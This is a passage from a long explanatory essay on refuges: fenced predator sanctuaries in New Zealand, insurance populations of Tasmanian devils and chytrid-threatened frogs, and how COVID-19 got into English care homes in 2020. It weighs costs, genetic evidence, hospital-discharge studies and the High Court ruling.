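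Efficacy matters less. Lowering the leaky fence's efficacy to 0.8 or raising that of trapping to 0.7 shortens the leaky fence's range by about 90 hectares but does not change the order of the three options. The recovery of two native species of skink, a kind of lizard, inside fences and in trapped areas broadly agreed with the model.

Using an efficacy score means assuming that removing 60% of the predators brings a proportional benefit. But a population of saddlebacks (tīeke) may still die out with 40% of the predators left, in which case even cheap trapping is a waste of money for that species. Norbury and colleagues therefore exclude species that only a full fence has adequately protected on the mainland. Predator Free NZ's claim that large ring fences are more cost-effective than other forms of predator control makes sense for those species, but the model's results contradict it for hardier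 ones.

### The "expensive zoos" dispute

Norbury and colleagues were responding to an argument that Scofield and colleagues started in 2011. Scofield, a curator at Canterbury Museum, and two economists surveyed 15 organisations that ran fenced sanctuaries and received 12 replies. They concluded that many sanctuaries were little more than expensive zoos surrounded by degraded habitat. No release into a fenced site had yet improved any species' official threat status, and no published study showed that New Zealand's fences raised the survival or breeding success of native birds. They also argued that a population permanently dependent on a fence can't count as self-sustaining.

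Much of Scofield and colleagues' case was about money. *Cost-effectiveness of exclusion fencing for stoat and other pest control* (Clapperton and Day, 2001), an earlier government report, had encouraged the building of fences. Scofield and colleagues called its comparison flawed because it did not discount future costs. This favours fences, because most of a fence's cost comes at the start, while trapping costs continue every year.

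Newspapers then misreported the critique. The NZ Herald gave NZ$3,365 per hectare as the annual cost of maintaining fenced forest, compared with NZ$29 on Little Barrier Island, and Hawkes Bay Today repeated the comparison. The NZ$29 is the yearly cost of upkeep, but the NZ$3,365 is the one-off cost of building the fences, NZ$24 million divided by 7,133 hectares. Scofield and colleagues made the mistake easy by setting the building cost beside the annual cost of trapping and calling it one to two orders of magnitude greater.

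The paper estimates depreciation, the loss of value as the fences wear out, at about NZ$880,000 a year for all the projects, and maintenance materials at about NZ$193,000. Together these give a fairer figure of roughly NZ$150 per hectare a year. This is five times the cost on Little Barrier, but close to the NZ$115 to NZ$155 that managers spent on trapping and poisoning to protect the kōkako, a threatened forest bird, in unfenced forest. Other unfenced projects cost between NZ$11 and NZ$96.

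The estimate is low because it leaves out labour and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Running a sanctuary also costs much more than maintaining its fence. Zealandia's budget for 2006 was NZ$1.2 million, or nearly NZ$4,800 per hectare, though the money also supported a visitor attraction, which had 89,000 visitors in the year to June 2011.

Innes and colleagues accepted that fences are expensive but rejected change in threat status as the test of their success. Threat status describes a whole species, and officials judge changes in it over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Apart from Zealandia, every fenced sanctuary larger than 60 hectares dated from 2004 or later, so none of these could have passed the test by 2011. They also pointed out that islands need permanent vigilance too and cannot substitute for the mainland, because 75 of the 100 types of environment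 in a national classification do not occur on any island in blocks larger than 100 hectares.

There was also some evidence that fenced sanctuaries helped. Over ten years, conservationists had moved threatened animals to fenced sites 63 times and to pest-free islands 82 times. Saddlebacks and hihi, another forest bird, had failed to establish in unfenced sanctuaries, at least partly because they could not withstand even a few predators.

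Scofield and Cullen's rejoinder, *Fenced sanctuaries need critical evaluation* (2012), said that three of their main points still stood: nobody had properly assessed what the fences cost, nobody had properly assessed whether they helped to conserve species, and cheaper methods could improve the status of threatened species nationally. The 2014 model partly settled the question of cost, mostly in the critics' favour. Innes and colleagues have the better argument about species that cannot live with predators, because cheap trapping doesn't work for them. A full fence is therefore easiest to justify when it protects one of those species and no suitable island has room for that species.

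### Do the birds survive outside?

Birds can fly over the fence, so a sanctuary may help bird populations beyond its own area. After staff released whiteheads and tomtits at Zealandia, both species established or added to populations elsewhere in Wellington, according to Innes and colleagues. In their unpublished counts, numbers of tūī, a native honeyeater, more than doubled in gardens within 10 km of Maungatautari.

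The most detailed evidence comes from Orokonui, a 307-hectare sanctuary near Dunedin. Hakai Magazine's *Fenced Nature Preserves Have Benefits Beyond Their Boundaries* describes how researchers led by the ecologist A. J. Tanentzap counted fruit trees inside and outside the site before it was fenced in 2007, and again eight years after the first count. The trees had increased inside the sanctuary and up to 500 metres beyond it. The fruit-eating birds that were abundant inside also appeared, in smaller numbers, as far as 20 km away. Tanentzap thinks the birds are carrying seeds out of the sanctuary. He calls the patterns "very suggestive" but does not claim proof.

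These counts don't measure survival. Suppose 20 young birds leave a sanctuary every year, half the birds outside die each year, and none of them breeds. The number outside would still settle at 40, and surveys would find a stable population. Ecologists call such a place a sink, because only new arrivals keep its numbers up. To find out whether the land around a sanctuary is a sink, researchers would have to mark birds and follow them and their nests outside the fence.

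Birds' chances outside the fences probably differ between species. Tūī were already living there, so extra birds have a reasonable chance. Saddlebacks that leave a sanctuary meet the same predators that caused releases in unfenced reserves to fail. John Innes has proposed extending predator control outwards from fenced sanctuaries, and Predator Free NZ cites the projects in Wellington and Dunedin as examples. Such control would give departing birds a better chance and leave fewer rats near the fence to get in when a falling tree breaches it.

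## Insurance populations of Tasmanian devils and frogs

An insurance population is a group of animals kept apart from a disease so that the species survives if the wild population dies out. Fences can keep out rats, but they can't stop animals from infecting each other, so once a disease is spreading through a whole species, the safest refuge may be a place where the species does not normally live. Australia's largest insurance population consists of Tasmanian devils, and zoos hold similar colonies of frogs that a fungus has nearly wiped out. For both devils and frogs, keeping the disease out has been easier than returning animals to the wild.

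### A cancer that spreads by biting

The Tasmanian devil is the largest living marsupial carnivore, and its only native wild population is in Tasmania. Devils bite each other when they fight over carcasses or mates, and a bite can transfer living cancer cells, which grow into tumours around the mouth. Most infected devils die within months of the first visible tumour, often of starvation.

An immune system should reject cells from another animal. Tran reports in *A Hell of a Disease* that devils rejected experimental skin grafts from other devils after 14 days. The tumour escapes rejection because its cells stop displaying the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign.

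Researchers first recorded devil facial tumour disease in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996, and it has since spread across most of the island. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) gives an average decline of 77% at nine infected sites. Science News' *A highly contagious face cancer may not wipe out Tasmanian devils* puts the wild population at about 25,000 in 2020, down 83% from 150,000 in the 1990s. That count is still the one to use, although some press reports give a decline of 90%.

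Many diseases fade as their hosts become scarce, because sick animals meet fewer healthy ones. Devils seek each other out to mate even when few are left, so early models assumed that the cancer would spread just as fast through a thin population. These models predicted extinction. A planning workshop in Hobart, which CBSG's *Tasmanian Devil PHVA Final Report* (2008) describes, expected the species to disappear within 25 to 30 years. (CBSG was the Conservation Breeding Specialist Group, an international network that advises on captive breeding.)

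### Removing sick devils on the Forestier Peninsula

Managers first tried to clear the disease from the Forestier Peninsula in the south-east, which a narrow neck of land joins to the rest of Tasmania. The trial ran from 2004 to 2010, according to Australian Geographic's *Tasmanian devil cull won't save the species* (2011). Researchers trapped devils two to five times a year and killed those with tumours, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year (Carpenter 2011, BBC News). They compared the results with those from a similar site where they removed no devils.

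The trial failed. Research Career's *devil destruction gives clues on cancer evolution* estimates that the team removed about a third of the peninsula's devils between 2006 and 2010, yet the disease spread no more slowly than at the comparison site and the population fared no better. Most of the devils they killed would soon have died of the cancer anyway. The removals may also have changed how the tumour evolved. *Anthropogenic selection enhances cancer evolution in Tasmanian devil tumours* investigated this possibility with samples from 253 sick devils.

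Infected devils can look healthy for a year or more, so trappers released some that already had the cancer. About 20% of the population never entered a trap. Sick animals may also have kept coming in from outside.

If each infected devil infects 3.5 others, the peak rate in a later estimate, and trap-shy devils spread the disease as much as the rest, the trap-shy fifth would cause 0.7 new infections per case and the other devils 2.8. The total must fall below 1 for the disease to decline, so the trappable devils would have to cause fewer than 0.3. By this rough calculation, trappers making only a few visits a year would have to prevent about 89% of the infections those devils cause.

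Nick Beeton and Hamish McCallum modelled more aggressive removal and found that the rate needed was not achievable in the field. *Managing devil-facial tumour disease to prevent extinction* reports that managers also considered barriers around the remaining disease-free populations but rejected them as impractical, although the insurance programme includes a fenced peninsula.

### Founders, quarantine and the space problem

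The government's Save the Tasmanian Devil Program set up the insurance population in 2006. *No evidence of inbreeding depression in a Tasmanian devil insurance population* describes 122 founders, which staff collected in four intakes between 2005 and 2008. Staff preferred young devils that had just left their mothers, because devils usually catch the cancer once they start mating, at about two years old. Most founders came from the north-west, which the disease had not reached. The programme added them to 112 devils already in captivity, all descended from 25 animals.

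Quarantine had to last longer than an infected devil can look healthy. *Immunization Strategies Producing a Humoral IgG Immune Response* describes 11 wild-born devils that staff had isolated for 30 months before treating them as disease-free.

The programme aimed to keep 95% of the founders' genetic diversity for 50 years, with a target effective population of 500. By the approximation used earlier for island birds, a population of that effective size loses 0.1% of its diversity per generation. With two-year generations, it would lose about 2.5% in 50 years, half the loss the programme allowed.

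The number of living animals has to be much larger, although zoo keepers can narrow the gap by choosing which devils breed. The 2008 workshop estimated how many devils each kind of housing would need to hold:

| Housing | Devils | Effective population |
|---|---|---|
| Closely managed captivity | 450 | 150 |
| Islands and fenced peninsulas | 350 | 35 |
| Large free-range enclosures | 1,575 | 315 |
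| Total | 2,375 | 500 |

The free-range figure was very uncertain because almost nobody had kept devils that way. The programme never came close to the total. *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils* describes more than 650 devils in 35 Australian zoos, fenced enclosures, an island and a fenced peninsula. Even if keepers had managed all 650 as closely as zoo animals, the effective population would have been about 217. By the same approximation, a population of that size would still keep about 94% of the diversity for 50 years, so the shortfall in space was less serious than it looks.

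Spreading the devils across many sites protects the species against fire, escape or infection at any one of them. A site with a 1% chance of disaster each year would have a 39% chance of at least one disaster in 50 years, but managers could restock it from the other sites. Managers also move devils between sites every year. These transfers can spread disease, as transfers between islands can, so managers follow strict biosecurity rules.

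Some people opposed the programme from the start. CPSG, which ran the 2008 workshop under an earlier name, recalls fears that captive breeding would take money from field research and that tourists would stop visiting Tasmania if they could see devils elsewhere. These disputes delayed transfers of animals until the workshop, which CPSG says settled many of the disagreements.

The best evidence that the insurance population preserved the species' genes is a comparison of more than 1,300 wild and insurance devils from 31 sites, described in the University of Sydney's *Endangered Tasmanian devils insured against future threats* (2022). The researchers found no substantial difference between the two groups, either in diversity across the genome or in more than 500 genes involved in immunity and reproduction. Carolyn Hogg, a co-author who works with the programme, partly credited orphaned young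 from diseased areas, which brought recent genetic changes into the insurance population. But Storfer and colleagues note that while inbreeding had fallen in zoos and wildlife parks, it had not fallen on Maria Island, where nobody chooses the breeding pairs.

### Maria Island and the penguins

Maria Island is a national park of 116 square kilometres off Tasmania's east coast. It had no devils and no history of the disease, and the sea kept infected animals away. Devils there could hunt, compete and choose mates as they do in the wild. The programme released 28 in 2012 and 2013, and by 2016 there were more than 100.

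The island also had a colony of little penguins, once counted at 3,000 breeding pairs. Live Science's *Tasmanian devils wipe out colony of little penguins in major conservation backfire* reported in 2021 that a government survey had found none left. Ornithologist Eric Woehler, head of BirdLife Tasmania, said the devils had eaten adults and young and the surviving penguins had abandoned the colony. A 2020 study had already found that devils were reducing the island's population of short-tailed shearwaters.

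The department responsible had predicted in a 2011 report that devils would harm the penguin and shearwater colonies. The 2008 workshop had also anticipated the growth in devil numbers, which Live Science describes as out of control. It expected the island to hold 80 to 120 devils. The department later aimed for 60 to 90 to limit the damage.

Hogg defended the introduction in Popular Science's *Disease plagues Tasmanian devils—except for on one island*, saying managers knew they would lose the penguins. A risk assessment had found that a disease-free place to breed wild devils was worth more than the colony. Tasmania has between 110,000 and 190,000 pairs of little penguins, so the colony was at most 2.7% of the total. Researchers also think the devils helped the island's eastern barred bandicoots, which are endangered on the Australian mainland, by driving possums into the trees.

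Popular Science adds that penguins on a neighbouring island began to decline at about the same time, which suggests that something else contributed, though it is hard to tell how much. Smithsonian magazine's *Tasmanian Devils Wipe Out an Entire Colony of Little Penguins* dates the 3,000 pairs to 2012, but Woehler said park staff had not monitored the penguins for 12 years, which would put the last count well before the devils arrived. Devils are still the most likely main cause, given the department's own prediction.

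Woehler wanted managers to remove the devils, arguing that the penguins would return and that other insurance populations would be enough. The department replied that it monitors the devils continually, adapts its work to new evidence and still needs the island. The choice was defensible because it put an endangered species ahead of a small share of a common one. Failing to count the penguins is much harder to defend, because without counts managers could not tell when the island was close to losing all its penguins.

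### What happened to released devils

In late 2015 and early 2016 the programme released 49 captive-bred devils on the Forestier Peninsula. They were meant to join about 30 wild devils on the adjoining Tasman Peninsula and form a second disease-free population outside captivity. Drivers killed 16 of the 49 within six weeks.

Hogg's team found that devils from families with more generations in captivity were more likely to use roads, apparently because they had grown used to the sound of vehicles. The 2022 genetic comparison could not detect this problem, because a colony can keep nearly all of its founders' genes while its animals lose the habits they need in the wild.

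For its next 11 releases, the programme relied instead on devils born wild on Maria Island, where only rangers drive. This change is the strongest argument against Woehler's proposal, because zoos cannot supply wild-born devils. Roads remain a danger even to wild devils, though. In 2021 motorists killed more than 100 on one 25-kilometre stretch in the north-west.

The releases were meant to add genetic variety to wild populations that had shrunk, but some researchers think they could do harm. Wild devils have faced the cancer for many generations, and those that survive it pass on their genes. Storfer and colleagues warn that newcomers from a disease-free refuge could dilute this resistance, and that denser populations could help the cancer spread. Researchers at the University of Tasmania consider populations with a long history of disease the most worth protecting. *Boost or Bust?* urges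 caution for similar reasons but accepts that new animals reduce inbreeding. The orphans Hogg described should reduce the difference between the insurance population and wild devils, but nobody has shown that they eliminate it.

### Was the insurance unnecessary?

The outlook for wild devils seemed to improve in 2020, when Patton, Lawrance and colleagues published *A transmissible cancer shifts from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils*. They used differences between tumour genomes to reconstruct how fast the cancer had spread, and estimated that each infected devil had once infected about 3.5 others but now infected about one, a rate at which the disease persists without growing. Live Science concluded that sending devils to Maria Island had been unnecessary.

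The estimate is disputed. Stammnitz and Murchison challenged the genetic data behind it in their 2024 paper, *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*. According to Cosmos, they found that the earlier study had missed an average of about 47% of the mutations it should have detected, and they called the devils' outlook uncertain. Storfer and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, concede they overestimated the mutation rate but say a new analysis still shows the decline to about one.

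The wild population has also survived longer than early models suggested it would, and this evidence doesn't depend on tumour genomes. Storfer and colleagues describe two later models that followed devils for 50 generations, or about a century. In the first, the cancer died out in 57% of simulations, devils and cancer coexisted in 22%, and devils died out in 21%. In the second, devils had a 77% chance of persisting. Devils survived in 79% of the first model's simulations, counting those in which they coexisted with the cancer, so their chance of dying out is a little over one in five in both models. The review presents the second result as an improvement because it compares the 77% with only the 57%.

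People insure against much smaller risks than that. Managers in 2006 also had worse forecasts and little time, because they could collect healthy founders only from areas the disease had not reached. If they had waited for better models, the north-west might no longer have been a safe source. Fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house hasn't burned down, and setting up the insurance population was a sound decision given what managers knew at the time.

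Whether to keep paying for insurance populations is a separate decision and should depend on the risk today. Storfer and colleagues say that captive breeding and releases are extremely costly and do little to increase wild numbers. They attribute this to a recent population analysis but cite a news article about a vaccine, so the claim needs better support. Two of those colleagues, McCallum and Menna Jones, had helped plan island refuges at the 2008 workshop, when the evidence suggested a much greater risk.

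### A second tumour and the wait for a vaccine

One reason to keep the insurance population is a second transmissible cancer, unknown when the programme began. In 2014 a veterinarian, Ruth Pye, took a sample from a sick devil near Cygnet, in southern Tasmania, and the sample tested negative for the known disease. A second devil was later found with an identical tumour. Genetic tests showed that the tumours were a separate transmissible cancer, which probably arose between 2009 and 2012.

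In laboratory dishes, the second tumour outgrew the first even when it started with fewer cells. In the wild, it has done less damage than researchers feared. It had spread beyond its original peninsula by 2022, but Australian Geographic (2026) described it as still concentrated in the surrounding Channel region. The University of Tasmania's *Tasmanian devils showing signs of coexistence with second cancer* reports that, after more than a decade of monitoring, the disease is spreading more slowly than expected and devil numbers in the area are stable. Resistance to the first cancer may not protect devils against the second. Insurance populations are safe from both only while they are kept separate from infected devils.

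The boundary does not protect against a cancer that starts inside it. Each of the two known cancers began in a devil's own cells, and Hogg thinks devils anywhere could develop another. The risk is probably small in a group of 650, since those two arose in a much larger wild population, but it is another reason to keep the insurance population at several sites and inspect the devils for tumours.

A vaccine would let healthy devils live safely among infected ones. In trials on 19 and 33 devils due for release, the first vaccine produced an immune response in most of the animals. The Examiner's *Researchers develop Tasmania Devil facial tumor vaccine* reports that it did not prevent tumours, so researchers dropped it. In 2019 a team at the University of Tasmania began work on a weakened-virus replacement that devils would eat in bait. Oral vaccines of this kind helped eliminate rabies from 13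 European countries.

The number of devils that would have to eat the bait depends on the disputed spread rate. If a vaccine blocks infection completely, it must reach a share of the population equal to 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of devils each case infects. That share is 71% if R is 3.5, but 9% if R is 1.1. Baiting would have to continue so that young devils were vaccinated too.

Popular Science expected tests to begin in 2024. In July 2026 the Colossal Foundation, the charitable arm of an American biotechnology company, announced a partnership with the university and called the vaccine field-ready. According to the same announcement, researchers must test the vaccine's safety in dunnarts, small mouse-like marsupials, before trials in devils can begin. The foundation also described research into editing a devil gene to make the animals less susceptible. In October, Green Savers' *Investigadores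 identificam potenciais alvos para vacina contra o cancro no diabo-da-Tasmânia* (2026) reported that researchers had identified possible targets for a vaccine, so a working vaccine is probably still years away.

### Frogs and the chytrid fungus

Amphibians face a harder version of the same problem. The chytrid fungus infects their skin, through which they take in water and salts, and a severe infection can stop the heart. The fungus has spread across much of the world and has probably driven about 90 species to extinction. Some of the worst-affected species now survive mainly in zoos and breeding centres.

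The mountain chicken is a large frog from the Caribbean islands of Montserrat and Dominica. In 2009, as disease was destroying the Montserrat population, conservationists took 11 frogs into captivity. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* compared these founders with samples from 74 wild frogs. The founders' genetic diversity fell well within the range of 100,000 random groups of 11 drawn from the wild samples.

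That result shows that the founders were a typical group of 11, but a group that small still misses some rare gene variants. Each frog carries two copies of a gene, so 11 frogs carry 22. If a variant makes up 5% of the copies in the wild, the chance that none of the founders carries it is 0.95 to the power 22, or 32%. The founders could easily have lacked a rare variant that helps frogs resist the fungus.

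Captivity can protect frogs from the fungus, but the fungus remains in the streams and forests where they used to live. Other amphibians carry it without dying, so it survives even where the vulnerable species has disappeared. Captive-bred frogs are still susceptible, and many catch the disease after release. Trial releases on Montserrat have not established a self-sustaining population.

Researchers have therefore tried changing either the habitat or the frogs. The fungus does best in cool conditions and dies at around 30°C. In 2024 Anthony Waddle and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Australian green and golden bell frogs used shelters made of sun-warmed bricks. The heat cleared their infections, and frogs that recovered this way resisted the fungus later, even in the cold. The shelters are cheap, but they suit only species that will sit in warm places, and the experiments did not show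 that the shelters can rebuild a wild population.

In California's Sierra Nevada, some populations of mountain yellow-legged frogs began to recover even though the chytrid fungus was still present. Knapp, Wilber and colleagues (2024) moved resistant frogs from these populations to lakes where the species had disappeared, and found that this could re-establish the species across a landscape. Storfer and colleagues cite this work as a counterexample to their own warning about releases. However, these frogs came from wild populations that had survived the disease, whereas most captive colonies descend from animals captured before the disease had selected for resistance.

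### The exit problem

An insurance population is meant to be temporary, with the animals returning to their original habitat once it is safe. But keeping the colony healthy does not make that habitat safer. How hard it is to return the animals depends largely on the threat's biology.

The devil cancers live only in devils. If they killed every wild devil in Tasmania, they would die out too, and captive devils could return to land free of the disease. The original plan allowed for this, with the captive population preserving the species while it was extinct in the wild. It is more likely that some infected devils will survive, which is better for the species but leaves no obvious point at which the captive population can be ended. Even if a frog species died out in the wild, its habitat would not be free of the fungus, because other amphibians would sustain it.

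The longer an insurance population is kept, the harder it also becomes to return it to the wild. Released devils are more likely to die on roads the longer their families have lived in captivity, and wild devils keep adapting to a cancer that the insured ones never encounter. After 20 years in a refuge, a population may be less suited to the wild than when it arrived, even if its genetic diversity has hardly changed. Letting some devils breed in the wild on Maria Island slows the loss of wild behaviour but does not expose them to the cancer.

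The 2008 workshop called for release plans "as a matter of urgency", two years after the insurance population began. Such a plan needs to specify what evidence would justify a release, such as several years of stable numbers in diseased populations, and to begin with small trials in which staff can track the animals. It also needs to cover what to do if conditions outside the refuge never become safe. Managers might then release animals that can live with the threat, keep treating the animals' habitat, or accept that the refuge is permanent and fund it accordingly.

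## Care homes in the first COVID-19 wave

When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, care homes looked like places where older people could be kept safe. England had about 9,000 homes for older people, with an estimated 450,000 residents over 65, according to *Study Protocol*, the plan for a research project called Vivaldi. That is less than 1% of the population, and an average of 50 residents per home. Staff knew every resident, few residents went out much, and managers could turn visitors away.

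Carers had to enter care homes every day. They washed, dressed and fed residents, often many in one shift, and then went home. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that this close contact made outbreaks common among people whose age and illnesses already put them at high risk. The government knew much less about the homes than their managers did. Guthrie, Comas-Herrera and colleagues (2022), who advised the government on social care, noted in their review, *Consensus statement on the association between the discharge of patients from hospitals*, that no UK country could routinely identify care home residents, staff or visitors.

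Guthrie and colleagues cite an estimate of 29,542 excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) in English care homes between 4 March and 7 August 2020, or roughly one for every 15 residents. A professor confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that care homes had briefly overtaken hospitals as the most common place of death in England and Wales, which forecasters had not expected until 2040.

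*Risk Factors Associated with Nursing Home COVID-19 Outbreaks* reports that residents of care facilities accounted for between 19% and 72% of COVID-19 deaths, depending on the country. A national survey in France recorded 12,516 deaths among about 695,000 residents in spring 2020, or 1.8%. England's official count by mid-May was 12,409, or about 2.8% of residents, although the two countries counted differently and both missed many cases. Denmark did better, as fewer than half of its homes had even one case in the first year, according to Espenhain, Funk and colleagues (2023) in *Findings in Danish long-term care facilities*.

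### Staff as a route of entry

Managers could tell sick carers to stay at home, but many infected carers did not feel sick. In early April 2020 researchers tested everyone in four London homes with large outbreaks. According to Guthrie and colleagues, among those who tested positive, a third of staff and half of residents reported no symptoms before the test or in the two weeks after it. A rule based on symptoms would have missed at least a third of the infected staff, even if everyone had obeyed it. Only tests could have found them. *Changes in COVID-19 outbreak severity and duration in long-term care facilities* reports that English homes did not begin regular testing of all staff and residents until July 2020.

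Some carers and visiting professionals worked in more than one home and could carry the virus between them. Guthrie and colleagues describe an outbreak in six facilities in Norfolk and Suffolk, where researchers compared viral genomes from different patients. All six facilities shared a distinct lineage that was not found in hospital patients or elsewhere in the community. Only two of the 89 cases had definitely begun in hospital. The virus had most likely spread between the homes through shared staff or professional visitors.

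The largest source of evidence on working conditions is the Vivaldi survey, whose results Shallcross and colleagues (2021) reported in *Factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 infection and outbreaks in long-term care facilities in England*. They approached the managers of 9,081 homes in the early summer of 2020, and 5,126 took part. About 10.5% of residents and 3.8% of staff had tested positive, and 53% of the homes had had an outbreak, defined as one or more cases.

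The survey compared homes by their odds of infection, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After adjustment for other differences between homes:

| Practice in the home | Difference in odds |
|---|---|
| Paid staff statutory sick pay | 20% lower for infection in residents, 30% lower for infection in staff |
| Often used agency carers or nurses | 65% higher for infection in residents, 85% higher for infection in staff |
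| Staff often cared for both infected and uninfected residents | 30% higher for infection in residents, 20% higher for infection in staff |

These figures come from managers' answers at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the staffing practices or the infections came first. A home with half its carers off work because of the virus would have needed agency staff to replace them, which would produce the same association even if agency staff brought in no infections. Similarly, staff can care for both infected and uninfected residents only in a home where someone is already infected. More than four in ten managers didn't take part, and those dealing with a bad outbreak may have been the least likely to answer.

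The sick pay result is stronger evidence, because a home's pay policy usually predates its outbreak. Homes that offered sick pay may have been better run in other ways, but the Inquiry also found direct evidence that pay mattered. According to LBC's *Covid inquiry rejects claims of ‘protective ring’ around care homes*, the Inquiry found that some carers did not get full wages while ill or isolating. Some kept working with symptoms, and others avoided tests because they could not afford a positive result. Sick pay therefore affected how many infected people came to work and how many infections managers could detect.

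Homes also lacked protective equipment such as masks and gowns, because hospitals had priority. LBC's *Care sector was 'afterthought' during pandemic as virus 'spread like wildfire'* reports that some carers wore substitutes such as festival ponchos, painters' overalls and bin bags. A former minister told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the shortage was "an incredibly bad situation", but added that equipment does not always prevent infection. Nobody has a good estimate of how many outbreaks proper equipment would have prevented.

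### Patients discharged from hospital

In March 2020 the National Health Service expected more patients than its hospitals could hold and discharged everyone it could. English hospitals sent about 25,000 people to care homes in March and April, most of them without a test. The MJ's *Care homes were an 'afterthought' during pandemic, watchdog warns* reports the National Audit Office's view that nobody can know how many were infected, because the policy then was to test only people with symptoms. Testing before discharge became mandatory on 15 April, according to UA.News' *Inquiry finds failures in protecting care homes in Britain*.

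Accounts differ on whether ministers had promised tests earlier. BBC's *Covid* (2021) quotes Dominic Cummings, formerly the prime minister's chief adviser, as telling MPs that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had assured colleagues in March that patients would be tested before returning to care homes. Hancock recalled promising that patients would be tested once there was capacity.

Public Health England, the national public health agency, tried to measure how many outbreaks these patients had started. It used the addresses of people who had tested positive to identify care home residents, linked them to hospital records, and looked for residents who had probably caught the virus in hospital and returned shortly before an outbreak. SPS's *A data linkage approach to assessing the contribution of hospital-associated SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 97 of 5,882 outbreaks, or 1.6%, followed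 such a return. Guthrie and colleagues add that 804 residents caught the virus in those 97 outbreaks and 286 died.

A minister soon misquoted the result, telling the House of Lords that discharges had caused about 1.6% of care home deaths (Parallel Parliament, *Covid-19*, 2021). The study linked discharges to 1.6% of outbreaks and to 286 of the 13,971 deaths, or 2%.

The larger problem is that the method can count only patients who had tested positive, and most of the patients discharged in the critical weeks had not been tested. In Scottish data reported by Guthrie and colleagues, only 106 of 5,198 discharges from hospitals to care homes between March and May 2020 (about 2%) were of people whose most recent test was positive. Public Health Scotland linked ten of 348 outbreaks to those 106 people, though five of the links were tentative, and it could not do the same for untested patients.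 The English study also ran until 12 October, almost six months after testing became mandatory, so its 1.6% includes many outbreaks that untested discharges in March could not have started directly. SPS, an NHS advisory service on medicines, cites experts who thought the figure was probably a large underestimate.

Researchers in Wales avoided the testing problem by counting every discharge, whether or not the patient had been tested. Guthrie and colleagues describe 3,115 discharges to 544 of the country's 1,068 homes, 330 of which had outbreaks. Emmerson and colleagues, who published the analysis, estimated that the risk of an outbreak was 15% higher in the period after a discharge, after adjusting for home size, with an uncertainty range from 11% lower to 47% higher. The result is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter.

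Viral genomes can also help trace how the virus entered care homes. *Genomic epidemiology of COVID-19 in care homes in the east of England* identified 1,167 infected residents of 337 homes and obtained viral genomes from 700 of them, in 292 homes. The samples fell into 409 clusters of closely related virus, so the virus must have entered some homes more than once. Guthrie and colleagues reported that only 5.8% of the cases had definitely begun in hospital, and that the mix of lineages in the homes resembled the mix in the surrounding community.

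The genomic study has gaps too. It had no genomes from 40% of the infected residents. Because this virus mutates slowly, two separate introductions can look identical, and genomes alone cannot show whether a carer infected a resident or the reverse. "Definitely" is also a strict standard, so a resident who caught the virus in hospital but tested positive a few days after going home may not meet it.

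Guthrie and colleagues judged it highly likely that hospital discharges had caused some outbreaks, but highly unlikely that they were the main cause of the wave. They argued this partly because discharged patients entered the homes much less often than staff did. Scottish homes that received any hospital patients received an average of six in three months, while their staff worked many hundreds of days in total.

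Counting arrivals in this way understates the risk from patients, because someone leaving a hospital with many COVID-19 cases was more likely to be infected than someone coming from home. Suppose that over three months staff arrived at a home 600 times, 1% of them while infected, and the home took in six patients, each with a 10% chance of being infected. Patients would make up 1% of arrivals but, on average, about 9% of infected arrivals. Their share of the harm could be even higher, because patients stayed day and night, and one who arrived in March could start an outbreak that staff who worked in several homes then spread to the others.

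In *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot* (2026), the economist David Paton argues that there is only thin evidence that hospital discharges caused many of the care home deaths. He is right that no study has shown they did. But the studies are better at ruling out discharges as the main route of infection than at measuring how much they contributed, and a modest share of nearly 30,000 excess deaths could still be thousands of people.

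### The High Court ruling

Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers had died in care homes, challenged the government's policy of discharging hospital patients into care homes, and in April 2022 the High Court ruled parts of it unlawful. By mid-March 2020 ministers had been warned that people without symptoms might spread the virus. The judges held that it was irrational not to advise homes to keep new arrivals apart from other residents for 14 days, as far as practicable, unless they had tested negative. The judges did not need to know how many outbreaks the discharged patients caused, because the case depended on whether the government had considered the danger.

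The court criticised the official guidance for leaving out isolation on arrival, a precaution that required no tests. It did not say that hospitals should have kept the patients, and it rejected the claim that the policy had breached residents' human rights. New Zealand's rangers and Tasmania's devil keepers likewise quarantine whatever enters a refuge. Isolating new arrivals would have been hard in a home with shared bathrooms or confused residents who wander, but many residents had their own rooms.

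### Home size and infection outside

A care home's size was one of the best predictors of an outbreak. In the Lothian region of Scotland, Burton and colleagues (2020) found that the odds of an outbreak more than tripled with every additional 20 beds. Guthrie and colleagues treat size as a measure of how many people come in, and they found much larger associations with size than with hospital discharges.

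*Characteristics of U.S. Nursing Homes with COVID-19 Cases* (Abrams et al., 2020) compared 9,395 homes, 31% of which had a recorded case. Larger homes and homes in cities were more likely to have one. Neither the government's five-star quality rating nor a past citation for poor infection control was significantly associated with having a case.

Infection in the surrounding area also mattered. Guthrie and colleagues report that weekly care home outbreaks in Northern Ireland followed hospital admissions with COVID-19, a reasonable indicator of community spread, more closely than they followed hospital discharges to care homes. Danish homes in the region around Copenhagen had many more outbreaks than those in the other four regions.

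These findings fit the formula for breaches. The leak rate was high almost everywhere in spring 2020 because even excellent managers couldn't identify infected carers who had no symptoms. Homes differed mainly in how many infected people arrived, which depended on the number of staff and how common the virus was locally. If a home with 20 staff has a 30% chance of a breach, a home with 60 staff in the same town has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Reducing infection in the town would lower both figures, and this became one of the main points in the later argument over national strategy.

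Large homes could also have divided into units. If the 60 staff had worked in three separate groups of 20, each with its own residents, the chance of a breach somewhere in the building would still have been 66%, but the chance in any one unit would have been only 30%. The separately fenced enclosures inside Maungatautari work the same way. Each unit would have needed enough staff to cover absences without borrowing from another, which was difficult for homes already short of carers.

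The quality of a care home still mattered once the virus was inside. In the Vivaldi survey, homes with more staff per bed had lower odds of infection among both residents and staff. Inspection ratings from an ordinary year mostly measure things that have little to do with keeping out a virus.

### Homes where the staff moved in

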